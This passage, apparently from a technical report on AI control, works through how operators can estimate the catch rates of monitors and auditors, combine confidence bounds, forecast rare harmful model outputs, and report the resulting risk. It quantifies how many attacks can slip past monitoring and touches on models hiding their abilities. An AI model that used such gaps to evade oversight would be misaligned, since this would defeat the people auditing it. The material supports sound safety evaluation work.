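This method ranks only the inputs that have a sampling distribution. For the others, the operator can try the highest and lowest plausible values. If auditors recognise between half and nine tenths of flagged attacks, the 75% estimate falls to between 38% and 68%. Assuming five attempts instead of one lowers the 75% estimate to 24%, and a correlation of 0.2 between those attempts raises it back to 38%. The 65% to 84% interval extends at most 10 points from the estimate, and all of these changes except the one to 68% are larger than that, so a report that gives the interval without the assumptions leaves out most of the uncertainty.

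### Combining confidence bounds

Operators often have a separate bound for each input, perhaps from different teams. If two bounds each have 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, so their guaranteed joint confidence is only 90%. With three bounds, it is 85%. To guarantee 95% joint confidence for $m$ bounds, however their errors are related, each one needs a confidence of $1 - 0.05/m$, which is 97.5% for two and about 98.3% for three.

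Take the catch rate under a fixed budget and the auditors' accuracy. The best estimates are 75% and 90%, which multiply to 67.5%. Here are three ways to get a lower bound on that product:

| Method | Lower bound on the effective catch rate | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 95% bounds (67% and 84%) | 56% | At least 90% |
| Multiply two 97.5% bounds (65.5% and 82%) | 54% | At least 95% |
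| Take the 5th percentile of joint draws | 59% | About 95%, if the errors are independent |

Multiplying bounds gives a lower figure than joint draws because it treats both inputs as near their worst plausible values at once. Joint draws account for how unlikely this is, but only if the errors are independent. If the same people wrote the test attacks and trained the auditors, both estimates could be too high for the same reason.

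Robin and colleagues warn against a related shortcut, which is to pick a cut-off and then compute separate intervals for sensitivity and specificity. The equivalent for audits would be to report separate 95% confidence intervals for the flag rate and the catch rate, and imply 95% confidence that both hold at once.

### When the evaluation finds no misses

Suppose that a better monitor catches every attack in an evaluation. The calculation behind the minimum calibration sample of 299 also gives a 95% upper bound on the monitor's true miss rate $p$ after $n$ independent attacks:

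$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 200 attacks the bound is 1.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the total allowed error probability is fixed at 5%, it must also cover threshold error. Measuring the catch rate at the 5th-highest calibration score, the cautious choice described earlier, takes up 2.9%, leaving 2.1% for the attack sample. The bound then becomes about $3.9/n$. If all 200 of 200 test attacks were caught, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that live auditing misses at most 1.9% of attacks like those in the test.

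The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent. When the monitor catches every attack, the results give no information about how correlated the attacks' outcomes are. If the 200 attacks came from 20 strategies, the cautious choice is to count strategies, which gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of strategies that the monitor misses.

Even if attacks are independent, a low upper bound on the chance of missing one attempt can still allow a high chance of missing at least one of many. To be 95% confident that auditors have at least a 95% chance of catching all of the next five attempts, evaluators need 293 test attacks without a miss. For the next 1,000 attempts, they would need about 58,400.

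The same calculation applies to trajectories that nobody reads. *TRUST* (2026) describes a breast cancer screening system that dismisses low-risk cases. It chooses a threshold on one part of the data, applies it once, unchanged, to a separate 80%, and gives a one-sided 99% upper bound on the share of dismissed cases that have cancer. An operator could likewise audit a random sample of unflagged trajectories. But if a sample of 300 contained no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attack rate would be 1%, which allows up to 990 attacks among the 99,000 trajectories that go unread each week. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million audits.

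### Forecasting from an evaluation to a deployment

For the same reason, the number of attempts in a safety estimate is usually an assumption. If 10,000 test trajectories contain no harmful attempt, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful attempts is three in 10,000. At that rate, the 5.2 million trajectories that the running example produces in a year would include about 1,560 attempts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small evaluation by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response shows the harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if an evaluator tries it once, but its elicitation probability still provides information about the tail of the distribution.

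They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which increases with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

where $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the size of the deployment.

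In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $6 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 1 higher on the $\psi$ scale. If this linear trend continues, the score rises by 1 each time queries become ten times rarer, which gives a probability of 7% for one query in 10,000 and 37% for one in 100,000. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably find no failure, but a deployment of 100,000 would be likely to contain a query that often causes one.

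The main test used queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, an average error this large means that some of the others were off by a factor of thousands.

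The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security. Forecasts were more accurate in a multiple-choice test of whether models would choose power-seeking and similar options. The average error in the probability there was 0.05.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. The largest deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluations and used the same kinds of query. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to account for changes in the queries and to estimate the uncertainty of individual forecasts.

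The missing uncertainty could be large because a line through the top ten scores, like a threshold at the 10th-highest score, depends on few observations. Even an efficient estimate of the slope from ten scores has a relative standard error of about 32%. In the example above, an error of that size in either direction changes the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 37% to 15% or 59%, even if the height of the line is exactly right. An operator could get a rough interval by resampling the evaluation queries and refitting the line each time, but the interval wouldn't account for types of query missing from the evaluation.

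In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast error into three main parts. When the forecast uses the top ten scores, random error in those scores tends to make it too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. If the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation happened to miss, the forecast will be too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

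Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its risk is easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main tests. An operator that only buys access to a model can't do this. They also caution that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, so they checked their models with measurements not used in training.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improve the inputs to such forecasts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also used these estimates to predict the worst case on unseen queries, with good results. That test was fairly easy because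 they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries between a smaller and a larger set, so nearly every query in the larger set had another version in the smaller one. Rewording alone could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and analyzes the error in its probability estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, and scores estimators with a loss that can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. Both papers study language model outputs. Probabilities are harder to estimate for long agent tasks, because one trajectory can contain hundreds of choices. For now, an operator should treat a forecast number of attempts as a scenario to test, with a range of at least a factor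 of ten in each direction.

### A best estimate, a bound or a rating

An operator must still decide how to report these results to people, and AI developers have mostly used verbal ratings. In a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the pathways to harm well enough to agree on one. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from four threats, ranging from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

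A rating can reflect considerations that no sample measures, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities. It also avoids a false impression of precision. But readers can't easily check it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its rating. Without a number or a stated range for "very low", it is hard to say what evidence would have been enough.

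Ratings can also combine the level of risk with confidence in the assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the argument in Anthropic's report supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. A reader who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the expected harm rose or the evidence got weaker.

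A best estimate is more useful for decisions that depend on expected cost, such as how many auditors to hire. People can also compare it between deployments and later check it against results. But an estimate of 75% looks the same whether it comes from 200 attacks or 20,000, and people tend to repeat the number without its interval.

A conservative bound suits someone who has to approve a deployment and can't examine the data. It puts the burden of proof on the operator, because a small sample gives a worse bound. For the running example with a fixed budget, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 67%. But cautious choices accumulate. If each team adds its own margin, the final figure may be far from what anyone expects, and nobody will know by how much. Schwarzer and Niekum make a similar point about forecasts that tend to be too high. The excess depends on details of the method and the tail,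 so it isn't a reliable margin. A deployer does better to start from an accurate forecast and add a margin deliberately.

That argument seems right for audit thresholds too. The operator should give the best estimate with its interval, and derive any bound from the same draws so that readers can see the margin. A rating is then useful for the assumptions that the draws leave out. This is still needed when risk is written as a product of factors. thezvi objects that the factors in Anthropic's August argument are hard to measure, and notes that several of its claims would fail together if models turned out to have strong covert capabilities. Because such claims could fail together, separate bounds on the factors offer much less protection than they appear to.

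### A completed report for the running example

The table reports the running example under both modes of operation. All intervals are 95% intervals. The frozen-threshold column uses the random overflow rule, under which threshold error does the most damage. If the operator hired enough temporary auditors to read every flag, the safety interval would be 69% to 81%.

| Item | Frozen threshold | Fixed budget |
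|---|---|---|
| Calibration sample | 1,000 honest trajectories, one run of each task | Same |
| Attack sample | 200 independent attacks, 150 above the calibration threshold | Same |
| Threshold rule | 10th-highest calibration score, for a 1% target | Top 1% of each week's live trajectories |
| True honest flag rate | 0.48% to 1.70% | About 1% live; 0.48% to 1.70% at the calibration threshold |
| Flags or selections a week | About 480 to 1,700 | 1,000 |
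| Audit capacity a week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overflow rule | Auditors choose flags at random and leave the rest unread | None needed |
| Catch rate before overflow | 75% (69% to 81%) | 75% (65% to 84%) |
| Attempts assumed | One | One |
| Safety estimate | 68% (44% to 80%) | 75% (65% to 84%) |
| Safety interval if all five of five independent attempts must be caught | 2% to 33% | 12% to 42% |
| Assumptions outside the intervals | The monitor scores every trajectory; auditors recognise every attack they read; live work and live attacks resemble the samples | Same |
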